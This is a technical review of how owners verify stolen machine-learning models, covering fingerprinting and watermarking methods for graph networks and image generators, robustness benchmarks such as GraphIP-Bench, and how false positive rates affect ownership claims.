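Canary, the method in *Black-Box Verification for GNN Ownership Via Decision Boundary Fingerprints*, trains shadow surrogates and shadow independent models, then generates subgraphs that push the logits of the two groups as far apart as possible. The verifier needs only the suspect model's class probabilities and doesn't have to know how the thief stole the model. GNNFingers similarly uses shadow models to design its graphs.

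Across six datasets, Canary detected ten types of model stealing and withstood seven types of evasion. Its F1 score for the negative class was 35.68% higher than GrOVe's. The negative class is presumably the independent models, so the score would combine the share of independent models that the method clears with the share of cleared models that are independent. GrOVe had the most room for improvement here, since it falsely flagged independent models as stolen in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

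CITED, the method of Shen and colleagues, does without shadow models. It picks nodes from the target's own graph and calls them the model's signature. It starts by giving every node v the score

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_{v,q} - Z_{v,p}) - \lambda H(v),$$

where $Z_{v,p}$ is the logit of the node's top label, $Z_{v,q}$ is the logit of the runner-up, λ is a weight, and H(v) is the entropy of the node's class probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly. The owner keeps the nodes with the lowest scores. As published, the left term is always zero, because the runner-up never has a higher logit than the top label. The formula therefore ranks nodes by entropy alone, which is not quite the same as closeness to a boundary. A node with the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 is exactly on a boundary and has an entropy of 0.69. A node with 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 has a clear winner but an entropy of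 1.33, so the formula prefers it.

CITED then adds nodes that resemble the ones it has kept, favouring those with a similar embedding, similar class probabilities, and many neighbours that the target labels differently. Similar probabilities matter most. On Cora, choosing nodes by that measure alone separated surrogates from independent models by their labels almost as well as using all three (ARUC of 53.6 against 54.9), while the neighbour measure alone scored 16.4.

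If the suspect returns labels, the verifier counts how often they match the target's labels on the signature nodes. If it returns embeddings, the verifier computes the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the suspect's embeddings would have to move to match the target's distribution. With embeddings, the decision boundary only determines which nodes to compare. The evidence still depends on the embeddings' positions, so a thief who rotated them could probably escape detection, as with GrOVe.

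Shen and colleagues tested seven datasets for node classification, using 15 extracted surrogates and 15 independent models from five architectures. They compared CITED with GrOVe and with watermarks, including the backdoor watermark that Zhou and colleagues had found to vanish when the thief avoids the marked nodes. These are the AUCs when the target was a GCNII network, a deeper relative of GCN:

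| Dataset | GrOVe, embeddings | CITED, embeddings | Backdoor watermark, labels | CITED, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| CiteSeer | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| PubMed | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Amazon Photo | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Amazon Computers | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Coauthor CS | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Coauthor Physics | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

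The paper's text says that GrOVe also separated the models perfectly, but its table contradicts this. The label results are more interesting for the boundary view, since labels are the least information a service can return. They are good on the three citation networks and weaker on the other four datasets.

The independent models were probably harder to distinguish from stolen copies than the paper's definition suggests. The paper defines them as models trained on unrelated data, but they were most likely trained on the same dataset, because models must accept the same node features and use the same labels to be comparable.

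The test was also easy because the thief's queries came from the target's own graph and could include the signature nodes, so a surrogate may have just learned the target's answers to them. Signature nodes are ordinary nodes, so the signal might well carry over to a thief who queries with other data, but the published experiments don't cover that case.

The theory behind CITED has a similar gap, because it doesn't cover the attack that CITED is meant to detect. Shen and colleagues prove that a network whose weights differ slightly from the target's gives similar embeddings and, with high probability, the same labels. That covers a lightly fine-tuned copy, but an extracted surrogate starts from random weights and may have a different architecture.

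### How far from the boundary a fingerprint should lie

AnaFP, the method of Yang and colleagues that derives limits for the distance between a fingerprint and the boundary, starts from an input that the target classifies with high confidence. It finds the smallest change δ that flips the target's label, then multiplies that change by a stretch factor τ. The fingerprint separates copies from independent models if

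$$1 + \frac{2\epsilon}{c\,\lVert\delta\rVert} < \tau < \frac{m}{2L\,\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

The lower limit protects against missed copies. If a thief's alterations can shift any logit by at most ε, a copy keeps the fingerprint's label as long as that label's logit exceeds the original label's by more than 2ε in the target model. This margin is zero at the boundary and grows by about c for each unit of distance beyond it.

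The upper limit on the fingerprint's distance from the starting input protects innocent developers. At the starting input, every independent model gives the original label a logit at least m higher than any other label's. Each logit changes by at most L per unit of distance, so this margin shrinks by at most 2L per unit, and the model keeps the original label if the fingerprint lies closer than m/(2L).

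Suppose δ has length 1, c is 4, ε is 1, m is 6 and L is 1.5. The limits are then 1.5 and 2, and AnaFP picks the midpoint, 1.75, which leaves the most room on both sides. If alterations could shift the logits by 2 instead of 1, the lower limit would rise to 2, the same as the upper limit, and AnaFP would discard the input. In practice ε depends on where the fingerprint lies, so the method tries 500 values of τ.

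The upper limit has to be above 1, which is hard to achieve because the target must change its label at a distance where every independent model is certain to keep the original one. The owner therefore needs inputs on which the target is unusually easy to fool. When Yang and colleagues estimated m and L cautiously for an image classifier, from a pool of six independent models, no input qualified. Using the median estimates instead gave 56 fingerprints and an AUC of 0.957. But with medians, the limits no longer hold for many of the models in the pool, let alone for unseen ones, so the formula is still a good way to choose a distance but no longer guarantees the result.

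They also tested AnaFP on PROTEINS, a dataset of graphs that represent proteins. The network assigns one label to each graph, and the target was a GAT. The test used 120 surrogates and 120 independent models from seven architectures:

| Method | How it chooses fingerprints | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | Stretches the smallest label-flipping change | 0.926 |
| AKH | Uses inputs that the target misclassifies | 0.854 |
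| IPGuard | Searches for inputs close to the boundary | 0.636 |

This is the clearest evidence that a boundary method for images can work on graphs. Whole-graph classification suits the method best because each graph is a separate input. The search takes small steps, so it presumably changes the node features but not the edges.

Two details limit this result. Four other fingerprints in the comparison couldn't run on graphs because they require every input to have the same shape. Of the 120 surrogates, 100 were altered copies of the target and only 20 were trained on its outputs. AnaFP's AUC ranged from 0.736 to 0.971 depending on the kind of surrogate.

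Yang and colleagues limit AnaFP to classification. They suggest that a version for models without labels would need to replace the boundary with another structure, such as similarities between embeddings.

### Attaching a classifier to a GAN

Li and colleagues found a way to give a decision boundary to GANs that edit photographs. A customer sends in a photo of a face and asks for a change, such as blond hair, and the GAN returns the edited photo.

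The first method tested probes the GAN directly with inputs that make it misbehave. Some inputs make it return a distorted picture and others make it return the photograph unedited, and both results are conspicuous. Outputs were compared with normal ones using SSIM, a score that is 1 for identical pictures, and anything above 0.95 was treated as indistinguishable to a person. With a GAN called StarGAN, the distorted pictures scored about 0.4 and the unedited ones about 0.8 to 0.9. A thief could also detect the queries automatically. A detector that had learned only from normal traffic, and compared each input with its output, picked out the distorting queries with an AUC of up to 0.998 and the no-edit queries with up to 0.80.

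The distorting inputs were also poor evidence, because they worked just as reliably on a StarGAN that the team had retrained from scratch as on the target. The no-edit inputs didn't work on the retrained StarGAN, but a thief could defeat them by slightly blurring or compressing every output.

The solution is to leave the GAN's output looking normal and use a separate classifier to detect the difference. For example, with single-pixel images, suppose the target GAN adds 3.0 to the pixel's brightness and an independent GAN adds 2.8. The owner's classifier labels a pixel "bright" if its brightness is above 10 and "dark" otherwise. For an input of 7.1, the target returns 10.1 and the independent model returns 9.9. Nobody could see the difference, but the classifier labels the first bright and the second dark. The target GAN has no decision boundary of its own, but combined with the classifier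 it has one at an input of 7.0.

For real photographs, the owner trains a classifier f that lists 40 features of a face, such as whether the person is smiling. The owner then takes a photograph x with the true feature labels y, and searches for a slightly changed version v that minimises

$$\sum_c y_c \log f(G(v))_c + \lVert v - x\rVert^2 + \lVert G(v) - G(x)\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert G_j(v) - G_j(x)\rVert^2.$$

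Here G is the target GAN and $G_j$ is one of its internal feature maps. The left term falls as the classifier becomes less confident in the true labels. The other terms keep the input, the output and the GAN's internal activity close to normal, so that a thief who monitors any of them sees nothing odd. The owner makes 100 such photographs, sends them to the suspect service and runs the classifier on the outputs.

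Li and colleagues built three designs, which differ in what the owner does to the classifier:

- CFP-AE leaves it as it is and counts only the five features that are easiest to flip.
- CFP-iBDv1 trains it further to give the opposite of all 40 true labels when it sees the target's output for a fingerprint photograph. The training includes noisy, blurred, compressed and cropped copies, so that these changes don't hide the fingerprint.
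- CFP-iBDv2 adds training terms that group the fingerprint outputs together and push them away from normal outputs.

The verifier calls the suspect stolen if at least 80% of the labels match the expected ones. The table shows the matching share for the target, followed by the share for a GAN that the team trained separately with the same architecture, data and settings:

| GAN | CFP-AE | CFP-iBDv1 | CFP-iBDv2 |
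|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 100% / 50% | 94% / 62% | 90% / 40% |
| AttGAN | 100% / 42% | 92% / 34% | 91% / 18% |
| STGAN | 100% / 68% | 92% / 83% | 90% / 69% |

The method identified the target in every case, and the output images looked normal, with SSIM scores of 0.96 or more. But CFP-iBDv1 would have led to a false accusation against the maker of the independent STGAN. The experiment had only one independent GAN per architecture, which is too few to estimate a false positive rate.

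Li and colleagues attribute STGAN's poor results to its weaker editing, and expect high-quality commercial GANs to do better. But the cause may be that an editing GAN leaves most of the photograph unchanged, so the small change hidden in the input may also pass through an unrelated GAN and reach the classifier. If so, a high-quality GAN that edits only the hair would have the same problem. The owner could check by running the classifier on the fingerprint photographs without passing them through any GAN.

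The scheme is cheap, because it needs no shadow models and only several minutes of computing per photograph.

### Learning the queries and the verifier together

MetaV (Pan et al., 2022) works much like GNNFingers but isn't limited to graphs. The owner trains the queries and the verifier network together on both surrogates and independent models. The models' outputs can be class scores, temperatures or molecular properties.

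The weakness is that the owner has to train many models, which is why Li and colleagues consider MetaV unrealistic for GANs. They say a StarGAN takes about a week to train on one GPU, so 30 independent ones would take about 30 GPU-weeks. With fewer models, the queries and verifier tend to overfit to the ones used in training.

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LiteGuard*, the work of the same team as AnaFP, reduce this cost in two ways. They add checkpoints to both groups, which are snapshots that the owner saves while a model is still training. These behave differently enough from the finished model to add variety, and they cost nothing extra. They also give each query its own very small verifier,

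$$v_m(y) = \sigma(\langle w_m, y\rangle),$$

where y is the suspect's answer to query m, $w_m$ is a list of weights of the same size, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The verdict depends on the average over 100 queries. For an image classifier with 100 labels, each training run adjusts 3,172 numbers, 3,072 for the query image and 100 for its verifier. MetaV has to adjust all 100 queries at once, which is more than 300,000 numbers before counting the verifier.

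The tests covered five tasks. For training, each method had only the target model and one independent model, except LiteGuard, which also had their checkpoints. The test set contained 91 pirated models, including the target, and 100 independent ones.

| Task | Kind of network | MetaV's AUC | LiteGuard's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs into 100 classes | Convolutional | 0.68 | 0.94 |
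| Predicting a property of a protein | Fully connected | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Generating rows of housing data | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Predicting a property of a molecule | Graph network | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Generating weather sequences | Recurrent | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Only the photograph task has classes. The other four have no decision boundary, so one recipe can work for models with quite different outputs. On the photograph task, LiteGuard also did better than IPGuard, which scored 0.71.

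GNNFingers scored only 0.61 on the molecule task, although it had made no mistakes on 200 models in its own tests. The score was probably lower because it had only one shadow model on each side. MetaV also improved with more models. On the molecule task it reached 0.85 with ten models per group, about the same as LiteGuard with two, and with 30 it roughly matched LiteGuard's 0.94 with five. The table therefore mainly shows how many fewer models LiteGuard needs. An owner who can train 30 models per group loses little by using MetaV.

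The saving depends partly on whether the owner kept checkpoints of the target. LiteGuard's average AUC on the molecule task also combines very different results: 0.98 for pruned copies but only 0.65 for surrogates trained on the target's outputs.

### Image generators that start from noise

None of these experiments includes a diffusion model, or a GAN that starts from random numbers instead of a photograph. Li and colleagues expect their scheme to extend to such GANs but leave this for later work.

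For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, each of LiteGuard's small verifiers would need 786,432 weights, one for every number in the image. That is about 250 times as many numbers as one training run adjusts in the photograph test. With only a few shadow models, this would make the memorising that the design is meant to prevent more likely. The owner could first compress each image with a standard image encoder, and could use public generators as independent models instead of training new ones, as Yang and colleagues suggest for AnaFP.

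Attaching a classifier looks more promising, and TrajPrint already comes close to this by using a network to read a 48-bit message from the target model's image. The network assigns each bit one of two labels, so the diffusion model and the network together have 48 decision boundaries, and the adjusted noise lies on the chosen side of nearly all of them. Bit accuracy is much higher for the target than for other models, which suggests that the idea of Li and colleagues can work for diffusion models when the suspect model accepts custom noise.

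The verifier can't make such fine adjustments when a service accepts only text. Replacing a word in a prompt is a discrete change, like cutting an edge in a graph, so gradient descent can't move a prompt gradually toward a boundary. CSF avoids this problem by using vague prompts, which leave the model somewhere between two labels, with CLIP as the attached classifier.

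## Whether fingerprints survive theft and alteration

Most published survival figures come from the teams that built the methods, and each team chooses which attacks to test. The results often change when someone else chooses the attacks, as happened with GrOVe and the backdoor watermark on graphs. Studies that test several methods against the same attacks provide more useful evidence.

### Graph networks: the same thieves for every defence

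*GraphIP-Bench* tests twelve extraction attacks against twelve defences on ten public graphs, ranging from Cora, with 2,708 nodes, to a citation network with 169,343. Nine of the attacks start from real graph data, and three generate their own queries. Each attack gets the same number of queries, and the default target is a small GCN.

These models are easy to steal. With 54 queries to a model trained on Cora, a simple attack built a surrogate that agreed with the target on 68.5% of test nodes. Agreement rose to 87.5% with 2,031 queries, and querying every node in the graph added only about one more percentage point.

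Seven of the defences try to make theft harder by adding noise to the answers, rounding them or reacting to suspicious queries. None of the seven is designed to give an owner evidence against a thief. Most of them barely lowered the surrogates' agreement with the target. The two that lowered it most were PRADA, which looks for unusual patterns of queries, and a method that answers suspicious queries wrongly. On Cora, both also cut the protected model's accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. PRADA did better on CiteSeer, where agreement fell to about a third and the protected model's accuracy didn't drop.

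The other five concern ownership. Four are watermarks, including the backdoor watermark that Zhou and colleagues tested. The fifth, called Integrity, stores the target's answers to chosen queries and compares them with a suspect's answers. In the benchmark's joint track, every attack steals every defended model, and the team then looks for the owner's evidence in the surrogate. The verification rate is the share of the owner's test inputs on which a model gives the expected answer. These are the rates on Computers, a graph of products:

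| Defence | What the owner checks | Protected model | Surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | A chosen label whenever a secret pattern appears | 100% | 59% |
| Integrity | Stored answers to chosen queries | 100% | 48% |
| RandomWM | Chosen labels on a random graph | 100% | 15% |
| SurviveWM | Marked inputs meant to survive extraction | 100% | 10% |
| ImperceptibleWM | A mark designed to be hard to notice | 100% | 0% |

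A rate of 59% means that a typical surrogate gave the expected answer on 59% of the marked inputs, not that the owner catches 59% of thieves. The owner would still have to decide whether that is enough evidence of theft. The Computers dataset has ten labels, so a model that guessed would be right about 10% of the time, and SurviveWM's result is no better than guessing.

Computers is also a poor graph to rely on, because an unprotected target with the benchmark's default settings labelled only about 45% of its nodes correctly, with large swings between runs. The per-graph results are more informative. The table gives the median surrogate rate over the twelve attacks, next to the rate expected from guessing:

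| Graph | Labels | Guessing | SurviveWM | RandomWM | BackdoorWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 14% | 14% | 14% | 25% |
| PubMed | 3 | 33% | 34% | 36% | 33% |
| Photo | 8 | 13% | 12% | 14% | 48% |
| CoauthorCS | 15 | 7% | 7% | 7% | 41% |
| CoauthorPhysics | 5 | 20% | 20% | 25% | 70% |
| RomanEmpire | 18 | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

SurviveWM matches the guessing rate almost exactly on every graph, and RandomWM is rarely far above it. The thefts still succeeded. On CoauthorPhysics, the typical surrogate agreed with the SurviveWM model it was copied from on 98% of ordinary nodes.

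BackdoorWM keeps a signal on some graphs, but the rates are imprecise. On Cora and PubMed, the averages and spreads are consistent with a test that used a single marked node per run, which would mean each run scored either 0% or 100%. ImperceptibleWM's results were also either 0% or 100%, and mostly 0% except on PubMed, where about 73% were positive. The paper's text lists PubMed among the graphs where this mark fell to zero, but its table shows otherwise.

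### Why a mark can be in the target and not in the surrogate

Suppose a target network flags fraudulent accounts using the number of complaints, c, and a marker, m, which is 1 on the owner's secret inputs and 0 on every real account. The target computes the score c − 3 + 10m and flags an account when the score is positive. A marked account with no complaints scores 7, so the target flags it. This response is the watermark, because no sensible model would flag an account with no complaints.

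A thief queries the target with a thousand real accounts and trains a surrogate on the answers. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and m is 0 in every query, so the weight on m stays at its random starting value, say 0.2. The surrogate computes c − 3 + 0.2m. It agrees with the target on every real account, but gives the marked account a score of −2.8 and doesn't flag it. A thief who copied the model file instead would also have copied the target's weight of 10 on m.

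Marks used in practice are less distinct from real data. BackdoorWM's pattern sets 20 ordinary node features to a fixed value, and real nodes use some of the same features. The target's ordinary answers probably show a weak form of the marked behaviour, which would explain why some of it survives theft.

Adding queries doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. On RomanEmpire, BackdoorWM's rate stayed between 0% and 5.9% when the benchmark's team varied the number of queries and the form of the answers.

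### Rerunning the watermarks on their inventors' terms

An inventor could object that the benchmark implemented the watermark badly or tested it on the wrong task, and for SurviveWM this objection has some force. In the table for Computers, the protected model scores 100%, but in a separate series of tests on the same graph it scored only 10–11%, again the guessing rate. If the watermark was never embedded in that model, those tests can't show whether it fades.

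The team therefore reran SurviveWM with the original paper's settings on MSRC-9, a dataset of small graphs used in that paper. This time the mark was present in the target, with a rate of 88%. The median rate on surrogates was 5.9%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, and no trace of the mark remained after the attack most like the one in the original paper.

The three attacks that generate their own queries did carry the mark over, at rates of 41% to 47%. *GraphIP-Bench* attributes this to synthetic queries falling in the same unusual region as the marked inputs. In the toy network, a thief who generates queries sends accounts where m isn't 0. A watermark like this works best against thieves who have no real data.

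BackdoorWM got a similar rerun, with a thief who trains a network of the same architecture on the target's probabilities. This is the setting in which its inventors reported that it transfers. The median rate on surrogates was 70% on Computers and 100% on PubMed, against 2% and 20% for an untrained network. On Photo it was 37.5% against 10%. On CiteSeer and RomanEmpire it was 0%, even though the mark was fully present in the target. The original claim holds on some graphs, then, and an owner can't tell in advance which ones. (On Computers, two of the five targets had collapsed into giving nearly every node the same label, though leaving them out doesn't change the median.)

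### Fingerprints in the same benchmark

Integrity is the only one of the five that adds nothing to the target model. Its 100% on the protected model is trivial, because it compares the target's answers with themselves. Surrogates that copied the target more closely mostly gave more of the stored answers. On Photo, surrogates that agreed with the target on 93% of ordinary nodes gave 82% of the stored answers, those that agreed on 69% gave 54%, and those that agreed on 35% gave 29%. Surrogates from one attack were an exception, agreeing on 94% of ordinary nodes but giving only 49% of the stored answers.

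This is what we would expect from the toy network. The stored answers are part of the behaviour a thief tries to copy, so a good copy reproduces them. But a competent independent model also agrees with the target on most nodes. The benchmark doesn't report how many of the stored answers such a model would give, so we can't tell whether 82% is strong evidence of copying or no evidence.

The joint track leaves out the fingerprints made for proving ownership. *GraphIP-Bench* tests two ownership verifiers, GrOVe and CREDIT, separately and warns that their scores can't be compared with verification rates. GrOVe caught 74% of surrogates with a false positive rate of 0.4%, which is still the best evidence in the study that an owner can recognise an extracted graph network. Bolin Shen and Yushun Dong worked on both the benchmark and CREDIT, so the CREDIT test wasn't independent, although its modest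 scores (AUCs below 0.8) don't suggest favouritism. The paper doesn't include COPYCOP, and it cites GNNFingers without reporting results for it.

### Image traces under deliberate interference

*Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) is the closest counterpart for images. It tested 14 methods for identifying which generator made an image, all on the same 12 face generators: six GANs, three variational autoencoders and three diffusion models. Yao and Juarez trained each method on 1,000 images per generator, then altered images it had attributed correctly, keeping the changes too small to see.

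They considered two aims. Removal succeeds if the method no longer names the true source. Forgery succeeds if it names a particular other generator, which could get an innocent company blamed. They also varied what the attacker knows. The strongest attacker has the whole attribution system, the next knows only which generators are on its list, and the weakest knows nothing and applies everyday edits such as compression or resizing. No attacker sees inside a generator. (The University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack study finds*, a news item from March 2026, describes the strongest attackers as knowing the generator's inner workings, which isn't what the paper tested.)

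Removal was easy. With full knowledge, it succeeded on more than 80% of images for 11 of the 14 methods. With knowledge of the list alone, it succeeded on more than half of the images for nine methods. For six methods, a single mild everyday edit was enough to do the same. The table shows six methods that differ in accuracy and robustness:

| What the method measures | Right source, unaltered images | Removal, full knowledge | Removal, list only | Removal, most damaging everyday edit |
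|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features from a trained image network | 98% | 100% | 78% | 49% |
| Frequency statistics of small blocks | 95% | 100% | 93% | 81% |
| How often pairs of pixel values occur together | 91% | 98% | 85% | 51% |
| Distance from real photographs, in frequencies | 84% | 31% | 71% | 69% |
| Noise left after denoising | 67% | 100% | 10% | 14% |
| Distance from real photographs, in pixels | 64% | 91% | 2% | 1% |

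Yao and Juarez report that the more accurate methods tend to be less robust, and that no method was both accurate and robust in every setting. The ranking in the table also depends heavily on the attacker. When the attacker knows only the list, multiplying a method's accuracy by the share of images that withstand removal gives the share of images still traced to the right source. This is about 21% for the image network, compared with about 60% for the denoising method, which goes back to the work of Marra and colleagues, and about 62% for the pixel-distance method, even though the latter two look mediocre on clean images.

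Some of the robustness may be an artefact of the attacks used to test it. The frequency-distance method withstood the attacker with full knowledge better than the attacker who knew only the list, even though the better-informed attacker could always have used the other's approach. Yao and Juarez explain that, for some methods, the attack that should be strongest relies on approximations, which can make it less effective than a simpler substitute. They also warn that a method may resist an uninformed attacker only because one kind of attack transfers badly.

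Forgery was harder. An attacker who knew only the list succeeded on at most about 26% of images on average. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded on more than 97% of images for four of the methods, including the image network and the denoising method. Keeping the attribution system secret therefore matters a great deal, which is why Yao and Juarez later built SPRINT around a secret key. They ran the published tests of SPRINT themselves.

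The study altered only images, not generators, so it didn't test whether a trace survives when a thief fine-tunes the stolen model. The results matter most to an owner who collects pictures from the web, where sites routinely compress and resize them. An owner with many pictures is in a better position than these figures suggest, because each test judged one image at a time. If the image network names the right generator for 21% of altered images and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other 11 generators, each of those gets about 7%, so the true source would still lead over a few hundred pictures. The study didn't test combining results this way, and an attacker who could steer the wrong answers toward one generator would defeat it.

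### Embedded identifiers in altered copies

Embedded identifiers have had less outside scrutiny. The main outside results concern Stable Signature after LoRA fine-tuning. DiffIP found that the mark nearly disappeared, while TrajPrint lists it as surviving. TrajPrint's result is perhaps more credible, since both papers present intrinsic fingerprints as the better choice and this result favours the competing method, but a neutral rerun would settle the question.

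Developers' own tests of compression look much better. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) presents a watermark for text-to-image models and reports that both bit accuracy and detection stayed nearly perfect after pruning up to 70% of the weights. Bit accuracy was still above 98% when the weights were stored with four bits each, and both measures stayed above 90% with up to four style add-ons merged into the model. These figures are plausible, since compression and add-ons start from a file that already contains the mark. They don't measure what happens when somebody trains a new model on the marked model's pictures.

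Image identifiers may survive better than graph watermarks when a thief trains a new model on the original's outputs. Graph watermarks appear only on special inputs, but an identifier such as Stable Signature's is in every picture the model generates, so a thief who collects those pictures for training also collects the mark. Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues relied on the same effect when they marked a GAN's training images, and Fei and colleagues cite a similar result for a diffusion model. Neither experiment involved copying a deployed service, and not every kind of mark carries over.

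Feature flipping, the graph method of Zhou and colleagues, should share this advantage, but it hasn't been through the benchmark's twelve attacks.

### A test that would compare the rivals

Some studies measure the share of marked nodes that get the expected answer, while others measure the AUC over models, the share of images attributed correctly, or the share of bits recovered. *PRISM* (2025) identifies generators from frequency patterns, and it calls for standardised benchmarks because its scores varied across image collections. A larger collection of images wouldn't be enough to benchmark ownership checks, because their verdict concerns a model.

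A common test would give every method the same target and the same pool of suspects. The pool would need altered copies, surrogates from several extraction attacks, and independent models with the target's architecture and training data but a different random seed. Each method would give every suspect one score. The organisers would set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flags, say, 1% of one group of independent models. They would then report how many surrogates of each kind it flags, and how many independent models it flags in a second, unseen group. They would also list the access each method needs and how much accuracy the target loses.

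With such a test, an owner could compare GrOVe, which uses embeddings, with a watermark that needs only labels, because both would be tested on the same question at the same error rate. For identifiers, Fei and colleagues usefully distinguish checking a claim about one customer from searching a list of customers, where the search may also conclude that nobody on the list made the image. But they count images, so the test would have to fix a number of images per suspect and require one verdict for each suspect.

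For graph networks, *GraphIP-Bench* already has the shared targets, the attacks and the surrogates, and mainly lacks independent models in its joint track. Showing that a false positive rate is below about 1% takes roughly 300 independent models with no false accusations. This is feasible because most of the benchmark's attacks take only a minute or two, including the time to train a network.

It is impractical to train 300 versions of a large image generator such as FLUX to test a fingerprint. A test can instead use small diffusion models that differ only in their random seed, as Huang and colleagues did with four. An error rate measured on small models may not hold for large ones, so the test would also need the few public pairs of large models that share an architecture but not weights, such as SDXL and Playground v2.

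## Whether a match proves ownership

A fingerprint that survives everything a thief does to a model can still match a model that nobody stole. The probability that a match indicates theft depends partly on how common theft is among the models the owner tests. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 services, of which 10 run stolen copies, using a fingerprint with a 1% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate. On average, the test flags 9.5 of the 10 stolen copies and 9.9 of the 990 honest services. Only 9.5 of the 19.4 accusations, or about 49%, are right, even though the test classifies about 99% of the services correctly.

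| Stolen copies among 1,000 services | False positive rate | Thieves accused | Honest services accused | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 9.5 | 33.7 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 500 | 1% | 475 | 5 | 99% |

The 3.4% rate is the highest that Waheed and colleagues measured for GrOVe. In the last row, the owner tests only services that already look suspicious, perhaps because a former employee runs them. A match there is much stronger evidence than the same match in a sweep of the whole web.

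For a sweep, the owner needs a false positive rate of about 0.05%. Showing that a fingerprint is that reliable would require testing about 6,000 independent models without a false positive. Running a second fingerprint takes less work. If it has the same error rates and its errors are unrelated to the first's, the expected number of honest services that match both falls to 0.1, and 99% of the accusations are right. But an independent model that happens to resemble the target may well match both.

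### Which independent models the tests include

A measured false positive rate depends on which independent models the experimenters choose to test. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, studied how that choice affects published results for image classifiers. They compared existing fingerprints with a simple baseline called AKH, which Yang and colleagues later ran on protein graphs. AKH sends the suspect model only images that the target model gets wrong, and treats a repeated mistake as a sign of theft.

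Mistakes are better evidence than ordinary answers. Suppose the target and an independent model are each right on 90% of images and disagree on 15%. A random image tells them apart only 15% of the time. When the target is right, the two disagree only if the independent model is wrong, which covers at most 10% of all images. On at least 5% of all images, then, they disagree and the target is wrong. The target is wrong on 10% of images in total, so the independent model gives a different answer on at least half of the target's mistakes. In general, the chance that one such image clears an independent model is at least

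$$\frac{\delta - (1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha},$$

where δ is the share of images on which the models disagree, α is the target's accuracy and α′ is the suspect's.

Godinot and colleagues measured how many stolen models each method caught when it was limited to 100 queries and its threshold wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated models. SAC, one of the published methods, compares how a model's answers to different images relate to one another.

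| Kind of theft | Random images | IPGuard | SAC | AKH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruned copy | 71% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Surrogate trained on class probabilities | 46% | 64% | 81% | 78% |
| Surrogate trained on labels | 7% | 12% | 59% | 46% |

Random images are enough to identify a fine-tuned copy, so detecting one is weak evidence for a new fingerprint. AKH performs about as well as SAC and clearly better than IPGuard on surrogates, without searching for special inputs. In the opening example, a 5% false positive rate would mean accusing about 50 honest services.

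The team traced part of the problem to the benchmarks. In SACBench, stolen models repeat many more of the target's mistakes than independent models do, and the two groups barely overlap. The inventors of SAC built SACBench, and SAC looks especially strong on it. In the other benchmark, ModelReuse, the groups overlap heavily. The experiments cover only image classifiers, but the same concern applies to any fingerprint whose inventors also picked the independent models.

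GrOVe's tests include independent models with the target's architecture and training data, which are hard to distinguish from copies. Models that share pretrained parts are even harder, and few of the tests cover them. If two companies fine-tune the same public graph network, their weights start out identical, so their embeddings probably keep similar coordinates, which GrOVe treats as a sign of copying. The company that registered its model first could then accuse the other of copying. Image generators have the same problem, as the match between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 showed.

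A verifier can check whether a match comes from a shared public base model by running the test on the base as well. If the base also matches, the result shows only that the two models have a common ancestor. To prove more, an owner needs a fingerprint that appears in the fine-tuned model but not in the base, and has to test for it in other people's fine-tuned versions.

### Honest models that somebody has pruned or fine-tuned

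Honest developers also prune and fine-tune their models. Li and Liu (2025), in *WGLE*, object that these changes can make an independent model's fingerprint resemble the target's, which they call an ownership collision. They tested Zhou and colleagues' classifier, which examines a graph network's class probabilities on the target's training nodes, on 100 copies and 100 independent models for each of six datasets. The classifier made no mistakes until they altered the models. The table shows the results after pruning, next to those for WGLE, their own watermark. The shares of missed copies follow from their published accuracies.

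| Dataset | Share pruned | Independent models the classifier flagged | Copies the classifier missed | Copies WGLE missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 70% | 18% | 11% | 0% |
| DBLP | 80% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Photo | 70% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Computers | 50% | 22% | 0% | 2% |
| CS | 70% | 64% | 0% | 98% |
| Physics | 60% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

On five datasets, the classifier's only mistakes were labeling independently trained models as stolen. It may have learned to associate high confidence on the target's training nodes with independent models, a side effect of how its inventors trained it. Pruning an independent model would lower that confidence, which could then cause a false match.

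The pruning results overstate the danger, though. For each dataset, Li and Liu reported the level at which the classifier first made a false accusation, and they tried no level between 0% and 50%. Some networks are too inaccurate to sell after that much pruning. On CS, pruning 60% of a watermarked model cut its accuracy from about 90% to about 60%. Fine-tuning is a more realistic test, and there the classifier flagged no independent models on four datasets, 2% on CS and 15% on Computers, though 15% is still far too many for an accusation.

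When Waheed and colleagues made GrOVe robust to pruning, they added only pruned surrogates to the classifier's training data. A classifier trained that way could learn to treat pruning itself as a sign of theft, and they didn't test it on pruned independent models. Adding pruned and fine-tuned independent models to the training data could reduce this risk.

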